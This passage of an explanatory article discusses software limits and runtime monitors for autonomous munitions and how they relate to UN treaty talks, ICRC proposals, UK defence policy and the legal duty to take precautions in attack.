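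In their method, engineers derive each prohibition from a hazard or a policy rule, trace it to the parts of the design that affect it, and test it in realistic scenarios, repeating the tests after every software update. A separate program, the "sidecar", runs beside the mission software and enforces the prohibitions. Engineers can then retrain the mission software without changing the prohibitions, much as they can with a runtime monitor.

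"Never attack a tractor" is an obvious negative requirement for the invented munition, but no sidecar could enforce it, because only the recogniser on board can distinguish a tractor from a tank. Engineers would have to work back from the hazard. The recogniser confuses the two at shallow angles, so the munition must never attack at a viewing angle of less than 41 degrees, which means the planning tool must calculate the angle. Tracing the requirement this way would have made somebody responsible for carrying the figure from the test report to the software.

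The phrase "under any conditions" is a poor fit for tested limits, because further tests can remove them. "Never attack outside the signed search area" can be a permanent rule, but "never search over snow" should last only until someone tests the recogniser over snow, and a commander may have good reason to override it before then. A programme that kept both rules in one list would either allow overrides of the permanent rule or make the provisional one impossible to lift. It should keep two lists and give each provisional rule an expiry date and a note of the tests that would remove it.

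Fasano and Silva built their framework from published literature and case analyses and applied it on paper to a representative undersea programme. They did not build a sidecar or measure whether one reduces failures.

### The Geneva text and the Review Conference

International rules are at an earlier stage. Before the November conference, the UN's group of governmental experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The limits under discussion closely match the fields of a mission file. In its 2023 report, the same group urged states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each state would largely decide for itself when such limits are necessary, and an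 army could apply them through a commander's order as easily as through software.

The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026, agreed on a mandate to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the stronger word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Most countries supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol at the end of their two years of work. A company writing planning software today therefore can't expect this process to produce binding requirements before late 2028, and it may not produce them then.

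The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which armies use such weapons, for instance by keeping them away from civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in time, an ability that a planning tool can't provide.

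A recogniser's predictability can change with the weather, so it matters whether a ban on unpredictable weapons applies to the weapon as a whole or to each use. Under the first reading, the army might have to give up a munition that is predictable in summer. Under the second, software that confined the munition to its tested conditions would help the army show that it complied. Other states would then have reason to ask who set those limits and how many flights they were based on.

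British policy gives planning settings an unusually large role. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable, but accepted that this involvement could consist of setting a system's operational parameters instead of supervising it live. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, tells defence projects how to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. Where the settings are the only human control, a planner who doesn't know the tested limits has much less control than it appears on screen. Planning software could support the required human involvement just as well by clearly warning about settings outside those limits as by refusing them.

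### Legal reviews and precautions in attack

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons without any new treaty. States review the legality of new weapons before fielding them, and American reviewers consider whether a system behaves predictably "in some or all circumstances", as the Lieber Institute's article explains. The article argues that runtime monitors make such reviews easier by keeping software within validated limits. A planning tool could enforce some of those limits before launch. If reviewers find a munition acceptable only over open ground in summer, a tool that refuses other missions gives them some assurance that crews will use the munition only in those conditions.

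The law also governs each attack. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

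Arguably, this includes running an available software check. An autonomous weapon's recogniser does much of the verification after launch, when it may be too late for anyone to step in. It is plainly practicable to run a check that shows within seconds whether the recogniser is unproven in the planned conditions. The Kunduz investigation faulted staff who had a no-strike list and did not consult it.

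One argument against a legal duty to use the software is that the law doesn't prescribe any particular tool. A commander has to do what is practicable with the information he has, and a scout's report that there are no tractors nearby may protect farmers better than a table of test flights. The envelope also describes the conditions in which the recogniser was tested, not whether civilians are present, so refusing a mission over open sea may protect no one. A strict duty could also discourage armies from buying the software, since only an army that owned it could breach the duty. Lawyers have had a similar argument about precision-guided bombs. The usual view is that an army that owns them doesn't have to use them in every attack, though they may be the only lawful choice in a crowded city.

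A duty to run the check and read the result is much easier to defend than a duty to obey it. Reading the result takes seconds, but obeying it could mean giving up a sound mission, and half the refusals in the earlier example were wrong. Still, a commander who has read that no test covered wet ground knows of a risk to civilians and must do what is practicable to reduce it. The company that lost its data link overrode the refusal, but it also cut the search area to one square kilometre and asked the scouts about tractors. If it had launched the original plan over nine square kilometres of farmland, it would have had trouble explaining why those steps were not feasible.
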